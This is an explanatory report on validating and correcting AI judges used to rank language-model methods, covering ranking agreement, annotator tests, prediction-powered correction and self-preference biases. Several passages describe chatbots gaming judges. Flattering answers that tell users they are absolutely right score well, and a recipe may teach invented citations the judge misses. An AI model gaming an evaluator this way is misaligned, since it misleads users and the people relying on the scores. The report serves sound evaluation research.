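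In the *surrogate paradox*, a surrogate is associated with a better outcome and the treatment improves the surrogate, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls it a common misunderstanding that a strong association with the outcome makes a surrogate valid, and notes that the paradox can occur even in randomised trials.

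A method can raise a judge's scores while lowering true quality in at least two ways. First, the method may affect quality in a way the judge misses. For example, a training recipe might teach a chatbot to cite sources, which the judge rewards, and also to invent some of them, which the judge doesn't notice. Second, the judge's scale may not match the true one. Suppose a rise from 8 to 10 on the judge's scale makes no difference to users, but a fall from 6 to 4 makes an answer useless. A method that improves its good answers and spoils a few mediocre ones can then raise its average judge score while serving users worse, even if the judge orders every answer correctly.

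In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) give the example of flattering answers that begin by telling users they are absolutely right, which score well with judges but do users little good. They propose checking each new method separately. Researchers use one method to learn how judge scores translate into true scores, then collect a few true labels for every other method and test whether the translation is still right on average.

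The experiment used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five versions of a system. The translation learned from the base version held for a copy of it, for a more expensive model and for a version with a different prompt. It failed for a version deliberately made unhelpful, which the judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a weak test because few developers build a chatbot to be unhelpful. The "true" labels also came from another AI model, GPT-5, so the experiment can't reveal errors that GPT-5 shares with the judge. But the check is cheap to run, and it tests for the method-specific bias that reverses rankings.

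### Do the tested methods represent later ones?

A validation study always uses existing methods, but researchers want to rank new ones. Schultzberg shows that a mixed set of methods can mislead. He constructs two groups of product changes, and within each group the judge's verdict is unrelated to the true effect. One group has higher judge scores and higher true effects overall, so the judge appears to explain 81% of the variation in the pooled data. A researcher who validated a judge on small and large chatbots together could get the same result and learn nothing about how well it ranks two large ones.

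The number of methods can also overstate the evidence. For a typical metric, Provenzano's 262 experiments carried about as much information as ten equally informative ones, because a few experiments with unusually large effects, two in particular, dominated the comparison.

Time is the hardest part of representativeness to check in advance. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated the passage of time by training judges on answers from older, weaker models and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The older models solved 17% to 26% of olympiad-style maths problems on a single attempt, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair consisted of a right and a wrong answer from the same model. Singh and colleagues trained three language models as judges, using three training recipes for each.

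All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that drop could be because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But training the judges on newer answers instead raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training was part of the problem. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers gave most of this benefit for two of the three models. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, in one case by 10.2 points.

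These figures are for single answers, not rankings, and for fairly small judges with special training. The accuracy of a large general model with a prompt may change differently over time, but a drop of this size can change a ranking that mixes old and new methods. Suppose a judge correctly grades 90% of an old method's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, but only 85% of each for a new method. If the old method's true score is 78% and the new one's is 80%, the judge gives them 72.4% and 71.0%, so the better method ranks lower.

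If this condition fails, the old tau still holds for the old methods but is little evidence of how well the judge ranks the new ones. Researchers need fresh labels for the new methods, starting with those that differ most from the methods already tested.

### Does agreement hold at the gaps that matter?

As the results on close pairs showed, a judge can rank methods well when their quality varies widely, but do little better than guessing when their quality is similar. Changes to a single product are an extreme case, because their effects are usually small. In Schultzberg's example, a judge accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 95% of bad ones. A product change raises the actual share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. If the judge accepts only 87% of the good outputs after the change, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, the measured effect is a loss of 0.25 points.

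A judge that agrees with people only across large gaps can still discard clearly bad methods. It can't choose among the survivors.

### Would a trivial ranker do as well?

A *trivial ranker* orders the methods by a property that takes no judgement to measure, such as average answer length, parameter count or release date. Adding one to a study takes almost no work, and a judge's tau is hard to interpret without it. Sentinel-cand, the translation metric that never sees the original text, served this purpose at WMT.

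The informative pairs are those the trivial ranker gets wrong. In an invented example, ten methods make 45 pairs. A trivial ranker that orders the methods by parameter count gets 38 pairs right, for a tau of 0.69. Two judges each get 40 right, for a tau of 0.78.

| | Pairs where size gives the right order (38) | Pairs where size misleads (7) | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 35 right | 5 right | 0.78 |
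| Judge 2 | 38 right | 2 right | 0.78 |

Judge 2 ranks the larger model higher in 43 of the 45 pairs, so there is little evidence that it would be useful for comparing two training recipes on a model of fixed size. Judge 1 has shown some ability to identify the better model when it is the smaller one, though seven pairs are too few to be sure.

If a trivial ranker does as well as the judge, the judge may still be good. Larger models are usually better, so even a perfect judge would agree with a ranking by parameter count. The tie means that this set of methods can't distinguish a good judge from a bad one. Fixing this requires adding methods whose quality the trivial ranker can't predict, such as models of the same size with different training, or a strong model told to be brief.

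### Does the score follow the intended quality alone?

Researchers can test Borsboom's requirement fairly directly by editing outputs. The accuracy score should fall when they introduce a factual error without changing the length or style, and stay the same when they change the length or style but not the facts.

In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a test around Campbell and Fiske's distinction. AutoMetrics combines several automatic scores, many of them from language-model judges, to predict human ratings. The researchers had a language model make some outputs worse and rewrite others without changing their quality. On three tasks, the combined score fell for 81.0% to 97.8% of the worsened outputs, whereas random scores would fall for 50%. The combined score was also more stable than random scores when only the wording changed.

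That result is encouraging, but the test is easier than it looks. On the same three tasks, tau between the combined score and human ratings never exceeded 0.37. A score can detect damaged answers quite reliably and still agree only modestly with people about which undamaged answers are better. A language model also selected how to damage the outputs, and the flaws it selected may be easy for language models to detect. People should write at least some of the edits, based on mistakes that real methods make.

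A judge whose score doesn't fall when the text becomes less accurate is not measuring accuracy, even if its tau is high, and researchers should assume that the agreement came from something else. A judge whose score changes with style can still compare methods whose outputs are similar in style, but it will misrank methods whose styles differ.

### Does agreement survive optimisation?

Circularity can end a judge's agreement with ground truth, even if that agreement was real when researchers measured it. If the judge overrates methods that developers built with its help, researchers should stop using it to compare those methods with others. Developers can still use it as a tool, as long as they use something else to decide whether the result is better.

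Schultzberg identifies a related problem that arises even if nobody trains against the judge. Once a company releases every change with a high enough judge score without testing it on users, it can't tell whether high scores still mean better products. It tests only the doubtful changes, and those results may look the same as before. He recommends still running a full test on a random share of the high-scoring changes.

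### Is the reference itself valid?

If the true labels measure the wrong thing, a high tau means that the judge measures the wrong thing too, and a low tau is no evidence against the judge. Schultzberg gives an example from Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines on its readers. He had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, rather than holding back the point to attract clicks. For 183 pairs of headlines, he compared the difference in ratings with the difference in clicks. Both measurements were fairly precise, but after he corrected for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks.

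He chose this mismatch to show that a precise score can be the wrong one. Whether the judge or the reference is the problem depends on what the publisher wants. A publisher that wants clicks should find another judge, but one that wants well-informed readers should keep this judge, at least for now, and find a better reference than clicks.

Statistics can't show whether this condition holds. Someone has to argue that the labels measure the quality in question, and the argument is stronger if labels of a different kind give the same ranking.

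### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who want to justify a judge increasingly use a test that has nothing to do with rankings. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge may replace a human annotator. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whether the judge or the left-out person agrees better with the remaining annotators.
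2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
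4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This test shows how much agreement is enough, which an ordinary agreement rate does not. People disagree with each other too, so the test compares the judge with a person rather than requiring perfect agreement.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict on 68% of items but didn't win against any of the three experts. None passed on a set of rated summaries either, but adding four examples to the prompt let two models pass.

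The related test in *AltRA-Test* draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement among the three gets noticeably worse. Of 201 combinations of a judge and a dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 with the best prompt for each. On one image dataset that also had verified labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

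So the test seems to work for assessing single labels, but it doesn't account for which method produced each output. The judge described earlier graded 90% of the outputs of both A and B correctly and still ranked them in the wrong order. With 100 items, it would normally pass against three crowdworkers who each get 85% right and make independent errors. The judge with 65% accuracy and evenly spread errors would fail against the same crowdworkers, although it ranks A and B correctly given enough items. A researcher who needs a ranking should compare the judge's ranking with a single annotator's, as Fernandes and colleagues did with Brazilian auditors.

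Passing also means little if the annotators hardly agree with each other. In simulations for *AltRA-Test*, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper therefore recommends the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was lower than that in several of its human preference datasets.

### Matching the evidence to the use

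Few judges will meet all six conditions, and many uses don't require it. On a pragmatic view, researchers ask whether a judge is good enough for one particular decision rather than validating it once and for all. For example, they can use a judge that responds only to length to discard the worst 20 of 50 training recipes, if the recipes that produce longer answers also produce better ones. Borsboom would still not call that judge a valid measure of quality, and nobody can predict when it will stop working.

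Medicine has a measure that fits this view, the *surrogate threshold effect*, which is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that makes a real improvement likely enough. Schultzberg calculates it for an imaginary customer-support chatbot whose judge scores explain 60% of the variation in the true effects of past changes. To keep the risk of a useless or harmful change at 10% or less, the company should release a change without a user test only if the judge's score rises by at least 2.94 points. 14% of changes meet this threshold, another 6% score so badly that the company can drop them, and the remaining 80% still need a user test.

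The threshold depends heavily on how good the judge is. If the company accepts a risk of only 5%, the threshold is 2.35 points for a judge that explains 90% of the variation and 6.28 points for one that explains 30%. For the Upworthy headlines, it was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no headline could qualify.

These numbers assume normally distributed effects and known parameters. In simulations with a 5% target, the actual risk exceeded the target in 20% of cases when the company had data on 100 past changes, and in 6% when it had 400. Most research groups have far fewer, but they can still use the idea informally by checking how large a lead had to be in past comparisons for the judge to be right nearly always.

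| Use | Cost of a mistake | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: discarding the worst methods before human testing | Losing a good method, which matters little if several are left | High agreement across large gaps, on similar methods. A judge no better than a trivial ranker may do, but then the trivial ranker is cheaper |
| Tracking progress: deciding whether successive versions are improving | Months of work in the wrong direction | Agreement on past versions of the same system, a score that follows the intended quality when it alone changes, and new human labels at regular intervals |
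| Declaring a winner: publishing or releasing the best method | A false claim, or a worse product for every user | Agreement on close pairs among the best methods, better results than any trivial ranker, no use of the judge in building the finalists, and true labels for the finalists |

The evidence for AI judges is strongest for screening, even after the dispute over TREC. A research group that screens with a judge should still send a few randomly chosen low-ranked methods to human testing, to check whether it is discarding good ones.

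Tracking progress with an AI judge is less safe than it looks, because each comparison is between two similar versions and small errors in the same direction add up. If the judge gives every new version an extra half point for being wordier, its scores will overstate progress by five points after ten versions. Comparing the newest version with the oldest, using human labels, would expose this.

A group usually has to compare only two or three methods to declare a winner. With so few, it can often afford to label a few hundred of their outputs directly, and then it doesn't have to decide whether to trust the judge.

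## Correcting a judge with a small number of true labels

A judge that fails the ranking test can still reduce the number of true labels researchers need. They collect true labels for a small random sample of each method's outputs, measure the judge's bias on that sample, and use it to correct the judge's average score over many more outputs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave this approach its name and general theory. The theory makes no assumptions about where the predictions come from, so it also covers judges that favour some methods, though a worse judge saves fewer labels, or none.

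### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

The procedure for one method is:

1. Let the judge score a large number *N* of outputs, and take the average.
2. Draw another *n* outputs at random and get both a true label and a judge score for each.
3. On those *n* outputs, subtract the average true label from the average judge score. The result estimates the judge bias for this method.
4. Subtract the estimated bias from the average in step 1.

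corrected score = average judge score on *N* outputs − average of (judge score − true label) on *n* outputs

The judge's expected bias is the same in both samples, so it cancels, and the corrected score is right on average. The judge reverses the order of the earlier methods A and B. The correction gives 0.660 + 0.040 = 0.700 for A and 0.695 − 0.035 = 0.660 for B, which are their true scores, and so restores the correct order.

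A real sample only estimates the biases, so the corrected scores vary from sample to sample:

variance = variance of judge scores / *N* + variance of (judge score − true label) / *n*

Researchers can make the first term as small as they like by adding cheap judge scores, but only true labels reduce the second. The judge is wrong on 10% of A's outputs, by one point up or down each time, so the variance of its errors is 0.10 minus the squared bias, or 0.0984. For B it is 0.0998. The true labels have variances of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.2100 for A and 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244 for B, more than twice as large, so estimating the bias takes fewer labels than estimating the true score directly.

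To separate A and B at the 95% level, the gap of 0.04 has to be 1.96 times its standard error, which means a variance of (0.04/1.96)², or 0.0004165. With unlimited judge scores and independent samples for the two methods, the number of labels per method is

- with the correction: (0.0984 + 0.0998) / 0.0004165 ≈ 480
- with labels alone: (0.2100 + 0.2244) / 0.0004165 ≈ 1,040

A group that labels exactly that many outputs has only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because half of all samples show a gap smaller than the true one. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas that account for this chance. For an 80% chance, 1.96 becomes 1.96 + 0.84, and the two numbers rise to about 970 and 2,130.

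### Weighting the judge's scores

The full correction can do worse than labels alone if the judge's errors vary more than the true labels do. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight *λ* that sets how much the judge counts:

weighted score = average true label on *n* outputs + *λ* × (average judge score on *N* outputs − average judge score on *n* outputs)

With *λ* = 0 this is the average of the true labels, and with *λ* = 1 it is the full correction. The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample happened to contain unusually good or bad outputs, as far as the judge can tell. The best weight is

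*λ* = covariance of judge scores and true labels / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of judge scores)

If *N* is much larger than *n*, the variance is then

variance of true labels × (1 − *ρ*²) / *n*

where *ρ* is the correlation between judge scores and true labels across one method's outputs. Since *ρ*² can't be negative, the weighted version never does worse than labels alone in the large-sample theory. It also gives a simple rule for planning, which is that the judge saves a share *ρ*² of the labels.

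For A and B, *ρ*² is about 0.60, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.79, and the number of labels per method falls from 480 to about 420.

The judge that reverses A and B therefore saves about 60% of the labels. The earlier judge with 65% accuracy and evenly spread errors ranks them correctly, but its *ρ*² for A is only 0.08, so it would save about 8%. How much a correction helps depends on how well the judge tells one method's good outputs from its bad ones. This ability is closely related to item-level agreement, even though item-level agreement was a poor guide to how a judge ranks methods.

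### A limited supply of items

Assuming unlimited judge scores is a strong assumption, because most benchmarks have a fixed number of items. If the judge can score only 2,000 unlabelled outputs per method, the full correction needs about 1,000 labels to separate A and B, hardly fewer than the 1,040 needed without a judge. The weighted version needs about 560.

Having both methods answer the same items often helps as much as using the judge. The table assumes that judge scores are unlimited, that on 20% of items exactly one of the two methods is right, and that the judge's errors on the two methods are independent.

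| Labels per method to separate A and B | Labels alone | Full correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items for each method | 1,040 | 480 | 420 |
| Same items for both methods | 480 | 450 | 280 |

When both methods are run on the same items, the weighted formula applies to the differences between their outputs. Its benefit depends on how well the difference in judge scores predicts the difference in true labels. The full correction saves almost no true labels in this case, because each item adds the judge's errors on both outputs.

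*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared the two designs on six datasets from the WMT translation competitions. Giving the systems separate items instead of shared ones raised the variance by 16% to 181% on average with human scores alone, and by 11% to 167% with the weighted correction.

### Why the saving rarely exceeds half

The best methods are the hardest to compare this way. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of correct outputs and 90% of incorrect ones. For a method that scores 0.70, *ρ*² is 0.60, so each true label is worth 1/(1 − 0.60), or about 2.5 labels without a judge. For a method that scores 0.92, *ρ*² is 0.34, so each true label is worth only about 1.5.

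Out of 1,000 outputs from the better method, 80 are wrong. The judge rejects 72 of these, but it also rejects 92 of the 920 correct ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. The full correction would need 26% more labels than using no judge.

Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge can save at most half the labels whenever its agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the method's true score, because *ρ*² then can't exceed 0.5. They also show that, with correct-or-incorrect scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the weighted correction with the best weight. Collecting more judge scores can't raise the savings above half, because that limit already assumes an unlimited number of them.

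A judge that agrees with most true labels may still not reduce the number needed. If a method is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its outputs at random, the judge agrees with the true labels on 82% of outputs and its bias is zero. It still saves no labels, because its scores contain no information about which outputs are correct, and nobody can know that its bias is zero without measuring it. In the earlier case of yes-or-no questions, where the method correctly answers every question the judge does and some that it doesn't, Dorner and colleagues show that each true label used with the judge is worth at most 1.125 labels used without it.

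They then calculated the largest possible gain for real models. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, it was below two, often far below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Even GPT-4 judging Llama-3-70B, a weaker model, gave a gain below two. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert votes as the true labels, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. Both judges and methods have become stronger since, and the limit depends on whether the judge is more accurate than the method it judges.

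Dorner and colleagues allow several exceptions:

- Judging may be much easier than doing the task, for example if the judge can run a program to check whether it works. If the judge makes only a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the method, the limit rises from 2 to 2/*ε*.
- The judge may give a probability instead of a yes or no. This raised the gain in every comparison they tried on MMLU. It still stayed below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5, but slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B.
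- Researchers can divide the items into groups and sample from each. A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger than the method on some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, however, the gain was below two in all 57 MMLU subjects. When those models judged GPT-4, it exceeded two in only six subjects for Claude and one for Llama-3.1-405B.

The first exception is the most promising. The other two change the numbers a little. To replace 1,000 expert labels with 100, a research group will need a judge far more accurate than the methods it grades.

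### When there are very few labels

The weighted version is guaranteed to do no worse than labels alone only for large samples. Researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same scarce labels, and a bad estimate adds noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of this noise exactly in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed scores and unlimited judge scores, the correction helps only if the correlation between judge scores and true labels is above 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50, which a decent judge should exceed.

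The confidence intervals are a bigger problem. The usual formula always gives a narrower interval than labels alone, even when the judge's scores are pure noise and the corrected score is less accurate. One experiment used predictions of protein structure that had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the formula's intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than intervals based on labels alone. A researcher could easily mistake the narrower interval for evidence that the judge helped.

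Mani and colleagues recommend *cross-fitting*. Researchers split the labels in half, estimate the weight on one half, calculate the corrected score on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. This removes the bias that comes from using the same labels twice, and in their experiment the intervals were about as reliable as those from labels alone. Cross-fitting also raises the minimum correlation to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), or 0.35 for 20 labels. A weight fixed in advance from older labels also avoids the bias, though it may not be the best one for a new method.

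A poor judge can make labels less useful even when the confidence intervals are reliable. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge on two rating tasks, with labels for about 10% of the items. Adding the judge made the labels worth 2% more on one task and 40% less on the other, a coding task. The 95% intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time on both tasks, but on the coding task they were much wider than they would have been without the judge.

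### Rankings with confidence sets

With many methods, some will remain too close to rank, and a corrected ranking should show which ones. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) give each method a *rank-set*, the range of places it could plausibly occupy. They correct each method's win rate with a small number of human votes and calculate a joint confidence region for all the win rates. One method counts as better than another only if it has the higher win rate everywhere in that region. If two of 12 methods are clearly better than a given one and seven are clearly worse, its rank-set is third to fifth place. For large samples, the probability that all the rank-sets contain the methods' true ranks is at least a chosen level, such as 95%.

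A test of this correction used 12 language models from Chatbot Arena. Each run drew 6,336 comparisons and revealed the human votes for 990 of them. The reference was the ranking from all 6,336 human votes. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, seven of the 12 models, including the top two, had a different most likely place from the reference. After the correction, three models did. The rank-sets from GPT-4 alone were also narrower, so its ranking looked more certain even though it was wrong more often. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave better results than the 990 human votes alone, but adding GPT-3.5's did not.

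The guarantee assumes that the human votes are a random sample, which rules out collecting more votes on close pairs as results come in. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops similar rank-sets for Bradley-Terry strengths that allow this kind of adaptive collection. It calculates simultaneous confidence intervals for the differences in strength between all pairs of models. If every interval contains the true difference, every pair whose interval excludes zero is ordered correctly, and every rank-set contains its model's true rank.

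Dorner and colleagues point out that the best weight for comparing method A with B may differ from the best weight for comparing A with C. Using both weights gives A two different scores, and the comparisons could then contradict each other, with A above B, B above C and C above A. A group that needs a full ranking should accept a slightly less efficient weight so that each method has one score.

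### Rating judges by the labels they save

If people will correct the judge's scores anyway, the judge doesn't have to rank methods well. Gao, Sicilia and Shi therefore propose rating it by the share of human annotation it saves, which they call the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*. For each pair of systems, they correlate the item-by-item differences in the judge's scores with those in the human scores. The ratio is the average of the squared correlations over all pairs. A ratio of 0.4 means the judge saves about 40% of the labels in a typical comparison.

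In their experiments, 95% confidence intervals for the differences between translation systems, built using only the language-model judge GEMBA, were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With 20 to 200 human labels added, the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human labels alone. BLEU, an old word-overlap metric, also somewhat reduced the number of human labels needed, but by far less than MetricX, a modern trained metric.

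The saving ratio separates judges well. Of the 595 pairs of metrics for Japanese–English translation, 500 differed significantly in saving ratio, compared with 338 in soft pairwise accuracy. But the ratio doesn't measure agreement, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi don't propose it as a replacement for measures that do. Because the correlation is squared, a judge that consistently prefers the worse translation gets as much credit as one that consistently prefers the better. Their ranking of metrics by saving ratio also resembles rankings by passage-level agreement more than rankings by system-level agreement. GPT-4.1, which was among the best at ranking systems at WMT in 2025 but mediocre on single passages, might therefore save fewer labels than its performance at ranking systems suggests.

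They also found that the standard significance test can give too many false positives when there are few labels. A permutation test was more reliable in their simulations, though less likely to detect real differences.

### Assumptions in place of labels

Some researchers try to save labels by making assumptions about the judge's errors. An old formula from medical testing, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, uses the true positive rate *p* and the true negative rate *q*:

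true score = (judge score + *q* − 1) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

For A, this gives (0.66 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.70. If researchers knew both rates exactly, they could correct any number of judge scores without new labels. But the rates differ between methods. Using A's rates to correct B's score gives 0.744, which is further from the true value of 0.66 than the uncorrected 0.695.

If researchers estimate the rates for each method separately, the formula is valid but inefficient. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the full correction has lower variance than this formula in large samples. For A and B, the Rogan-Gladen estimator needs about 700 labels per method, compared with 480 and 420. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which also corrects for the two error rates, shows when its correction is better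 than human labels alone. For the method that scores 0.92, the estimator would need nearly twice as many labels as using no judge.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, assume only that the judge's error rates lie within certain bounds, and look for the true score that best fits all the data within those bounds. The bounds come from the labelled outputs and get narrower with more labels. The resulting estimate is less noisy, but it is not guaranteed to be unbiased. On a dataset of toxic comments and another of unsafe chatbot answers, the method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%. Letting the bounds vary with the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce.

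Wrong bounds cause a bias that more data won't remove unless the bounds change too. The risk is greatest in safety tests, where failures are rare. If 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, an error in the assumed rate of false alarms shifts the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed rate of detection. The experiments estimated the failure rate of one model at a time. A small bias may be worth accepting for that purpose, but in a ranking it can reverse the order of two methods with close scores if the bias differs between them.

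Correcting a judge without any true labels works even less well. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone can't reveal how much a judge favours length or formatting. Adding these features to a Bradley-Terry model, a popular approach, doesn't solve the problem. If a long answer keeps winning, the data fit equally well whether the answer is better or the judge likes length, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. One of the paper's two solutions is to include at least ten answers whose quality is already known.

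### When to correct and when to label more

A pilot of 50 to 100 labels per method gives a rough estimate of *ρ*², or of its equivalent for differences if the methods share items. If the estimate is 0.5, the correction halves the number of labels needed and is clearly worth an afternoon of programming. If it is 0.1, the correction saves only 100 labels out of 1,000, and the group will usually do better to label all 1,000 and avoid the extra assumptions. The estimate is uncertain, so a planned saving of 50% could easily turn out to be 35%.

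Correction is most useful when labels are expensive, items are plentiful and the judge is clearly better at grading than the methods are at the task. It suits a group comparing small models using a much stronger judge, but is less useful for a leading laboratory choosing between its two best models. If those models score 0.92 and 0.90 and the judge is right 90% of the time, separating them on independent samples takes about 1,570 labels per method without the judge and 990 with it. This saves a lot of money, but the study is still expensive.

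Detecting a small gap between methods takes many labels whatever the judge, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Correcting the scores of 20 methods at 420 labels each would take 8,400 labels. If the judge is good enough for screening, correcting only the finalists' scores takes fewer labels.

Researchers must choose the outputs to label at random, or weight them correctly if they sampled some groups more heavily. If they label only the outputs that look doubtful, the measured bias won't apply to the rest. As in the ranking test, they need separate labels for tuning the judge's prompt. The correction also can't remove a bias that the raters share.

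## What can be checked without true labels

Correcting a judge takes at least a few true labels. Researchers who have none usually run a second judge and see whether it ranks the methods in the same order. Some also damage outputs on purpose and check that the judge's scores fall. Either check can expose a bad judge, but a judge can pass both and still rank the methods wrongly.

The limits of the first check follow from the definition of judge bias. A method's judge score is its true score plus the judge's bias toward it, so for any one method

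judge 1's score − judge 2's score = judge 1's bias − judge 2's bias

Subtracting one judge's score for a method from the other's cancels out the true score and any bias the judges share. If the scores differ, at least one judge is wrong, but matching scores could mean either that both are right or that both are wrong by the same amount.

### What a second judge adds

Han and Kim used their 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests among nine language models to measure what a researcher gains from a second judge. Before collecting the verdicts, they predicted that judges would often disagree with voters on single contests but still rank the models well, with a median tau above 0.8. The judges did often disagree with voters, but the five judges' taus ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of only 0.67.

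They then took one cheap judge from each of three providers and looked at the 23 pairs of models for which the human votes showed a significant winner. A judge reached a conclusion about a pair if its own verdicts showed a significant winner.

| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion | Conclusions that match the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
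| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

The share of conclusions that matched the voters averaged 0.80 for single judges and 0.90 for pairs of judges that agreed. The difference is statistically significant, but all of it comes from Luna. Requiring a second judge to agree removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions. But requiring Luna to agree with Haiku discarded 15 of Haiku's correct conclusions and kept its only wrong one. Without labels, a researcher could not tell whether requiring agreement had helped.

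Luna may be a better judge than these results suggest, because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off. The two larger judges, Opus and Sonnet, reasoned briefly before answering. Haiku did well without reasoning, so turning it off doesn't make every judge unreliable, but it could matter more for Luna. Since the benefit of a second judge depends entirely on Luna, the study can't show whether replication helps when all the judges are decent.

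Han and Kim also changed the plan after registering it. After seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, they dropped a planned sixth judge, an open-weight model, because they didn't open another hosting account. Dropping it can't have caused the failed prediction about tau, because even a perfect sixth judge would have raised the median only to 0.78. It could have changed the replication result, where the sixth judge would have been the fourth cheap one. They also changed how a majority vote among the judges treats ties and missing verdicts, but this affected none of the registered predictions.

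Researchers can also check a judge's consistency without labels, but consistency is a poor guide to which judge is best. Luna was the least consistent judge, both when Han and Kim swapped the answers' positions and when they repeated the same request. Opus was the most consistent under swapping, at 89% of contests, yet its tau was only 0.67. Haiku and Flash-Lite were the most consistent on repeated requests, but Han and Kim had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for those two judges and left the others at their defaults.

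Collecting more verdicts from the same judge didn't help much either. Han and Kim checked how many verdicts a judge needed to pick the voters' winner reliably on 23 pairs where the voters' preference was fairly clear (a win rate at least 10 points away from 50%). For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 pairs. Sonnet still failed on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16, even at the largest sample available (up to 100 verdicts). With human votes, 50 per pair were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs. That result is slightly optimistic because the samples came from the same votes that defined the winner. Still, for gaps of this size, 50 human votes on a pair are probably more useful than another judge.

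### Biases that a comparison can and can't reveal

Han and Kim had human votes, so they could measure each judge's preferences directly. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the judge's score and the voters' score for each provider's models.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
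| Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own providers' models, while Haiku underrated Anthropic's models and Luna strongly favoured them. A researcher without votes would see only the differences between the judges' scores. The 35-point difference between Haiku and Luna on Anthropic's models would be an obvious warning. But all five judges scored Mistral's model at least 6.6 points lower than the voters did, and comparing the judges with each other could not have revealed that.

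Flash-Lite favoured its own provider more than any other judge did, relative to the rest, and still tied for the highest tau, probably because the voters put Google's and OpenAI's four models in the top four places and Anthropic's three in the last three. The preferences of Flash-Lite and Haiku therefore moved their rankings closer to the voters' ranking. These preferences may partly be the decisiveness that Gera and colleagues found in many judges. The preferences of Opus and Sonnet moved their rankings further from the voters', and both placed Claude Opus 4 fourth when the voters had it seventh. If the voters had liked Anthropic's models best, Haiku and Flash-Lite might have agreed with each other just as closely and both been wrong.

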